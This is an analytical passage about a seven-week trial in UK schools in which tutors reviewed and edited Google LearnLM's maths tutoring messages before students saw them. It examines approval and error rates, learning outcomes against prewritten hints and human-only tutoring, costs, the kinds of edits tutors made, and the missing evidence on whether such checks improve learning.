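A human reviewer is slower than any of Khan Academy's checks but can judge more than the mathematics. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a trial in which tutors reviewed every message from Google's LearnLM before a student saw it. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 on the mathematics platform Eedi. It involved 17 experienced tutors and 165 students aged 13 to 15 from five UK secondary schools.

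When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. It had randomly assigned 91 students to receive prewritten hints and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. For each tutoring session, it randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision. The supervising tutor could approve, edit or replace each message LearnLM drafted.

The tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts unchanged (74.4%). The approval rate is 76.4% if it includes drafts with edits of only one or two characters, which mostly removed or changed an emoji. Eedi's announcement of the trial gives 82.3% under the same definition. The paper's figure is the better one to use because it follows from the published counts. Of the 926 changed drafts, 7.9%, or about 73, had edits of one or two characters, and 2,691 plus 73 is 76.4% of the total. The figure in the announcement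 may be a mix-up, since 82.3% is also the share of edits that changed more than ten characters.

The error rate of about 0.1% comes from errors in five drafts. The tutors found these when they reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count excludes any errors in drafts they had approved. The definition of an error was also narrower than in Munich, where anything likely to mislead a beginner counted. LearnLM also had a lot of help, because its prompt contained the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it and the correct solution.

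The learning results compare three kinds of help. Each range is a 95% credible interval, which means it has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) |
| Solved any later question in the unit | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) |
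| Solved the first question of the next unit | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than the hints at correcting mistakes. On the next unit, students tutored by supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those tutored by humans alone, but the interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. That is encouraging for an exploratory trial, but it doesn't justify the claim in the headline of Eedi's announcement that the combination "outperforms" human tutors. The trial measured performance on the next unit only on the same day, so it doesn't show what students remembered later.

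Sessions with supervised LearnLM lasted 5.1 minutes on average, compared with 3.9 minutes for a human tutor alone. The difference may come partly from the time tutors spent reading drafts and partly from LearnLM's tendency to ask further questions. However, tutors could handle more sessions at once with LearnLM, reaching their limit at 3.5 instead of 2.3 in an informal simulation after the trial. The simulation stopped when a tutor asked for help or left a student waiting for more than a minute. The researchers calculate that a tutor always working at this limit would complete 41 sessions an hour with LearnLM instead of 35 without it, lowering the cost of a session from about £1.00 to £0.86. Nearly all of the remaining cost is the tutor's time, since generating LearnLM's drafts cost less than half a penny per session.

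### What the tutors changed

Few of the edits had anything to do with false mathematics. The researchers sorted them by their main purpose, and multiplying the shares by the 926 changed drafts gives approximate counts:

| Main purpose of the edit | Share of edits | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | 410 |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | 311 |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | 181 |

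Roughly one draft in nine needed a **pacing** edit, usually to let the student move on. LearnLM often responded to a correct answer by asking the student to explain it, and tutors reported that some students became frustrated and lost interest. In one case, LearnLM asked a student to explain why option A was correct, and the tutor replaced the question with a one-line explanation. The original question contained nothing false, so an accuracy check would have passed it.

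Tutors editing for clarity often replaced a question that was correct but awkward. For example, when a student was reading a graph, LearnLM drafted a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context", and the tutor instead asked how many students were in the class.

**Tone** edits removed emojis or added a personal touch. One tutor liked to greet students she had already helped. LearnLM could not do this because its prompt contained no record of earlier sessions.

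Even among the five factual errors, a calculator would have missed most. One draft attributed the answer "Certain" to a student, and the tutor changed it to "Impossible". Another gave the value of the student's chosen option as 0.3 instead of 0.5, and a third included the word for "triangle" in Chinese characters. Comparing each draft with the student's recorded answer could have caught the first two.

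The trial does not show that the edits improved learning, because no student received the unedited drafts. Some of the pacing edits may have done harm. Asking a student to explain a correct answer can reveal that the reasoning behind it is wrong, as with the student who got −3 by a faulty rule. A tutor who skips that question avoids frustrating the student but may leave the misconception in place. The tutors knew the students and could judge when a question was worth the annoyance, but nobody measured how often they judged correctly.

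### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned students to the same AI tutor with or without checking and then compared what they learned. The LearnLM trial had no unsupervised group. *StudentBench* tested AI tutors without human review, but not the same tutors with it. Steinbach and colleagues randomly varied the errors in feedback, but they planted those errors. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* argues more broadly that building a component into a tutor does not establish that it works, and that evidence about human learning is much scarcer than evidence about the quality of replies.

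Khan Academy's removal of the Math Agent comes closest because it allowed a comparison of the same tutor with and without a check, but Stirrup reports only errors and delay. Most of Khan Academy's experiments also randomise conversations, not students, so one student may use both versions. Such experiments can show whether a student solves the next problem, but not the effect of a year of checked or unchecked tutoring.

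One experiment in the paper did show a possible effect on learning. When Udeshi and colleagues changed only the Math Agent's model, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, students solved the next problem 3.4% more often, plus or minus 3.4, so the improvement could be close to zero. With more than 40 experiments in five months, a few borderline results like this one would turn up by chance.

A check can help only the students who use the tutor. Asher and colleagues summarise a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, where students engaged with it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Khanmigo raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as Khan Academy's ordinary exercises. A check inside such a tutor would presumably have a smaller effect.

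The rarer the errors, the larger the trial would have to be. At about eight messages per session, LearnLM's five known errors affected roughly 1% of sessions. Suppose every affected student failed the first question of the next unit, and 66% of them, the usual rate with LearnLM, would have solved it without the error. Preventing all the errors would then raise the overall success rate by about 0.7 percentage points. Detecting that reliably would take nearly 70,000 sessions in each group, while the trial's comparison for the next unit included 328 sessions with LearnLM. Khan Academy, whose test of shorter output covered 352,000 conversations in five days, could run the comparison within a week, but half of the students' conversations would go without a check that is known to prevent errors.
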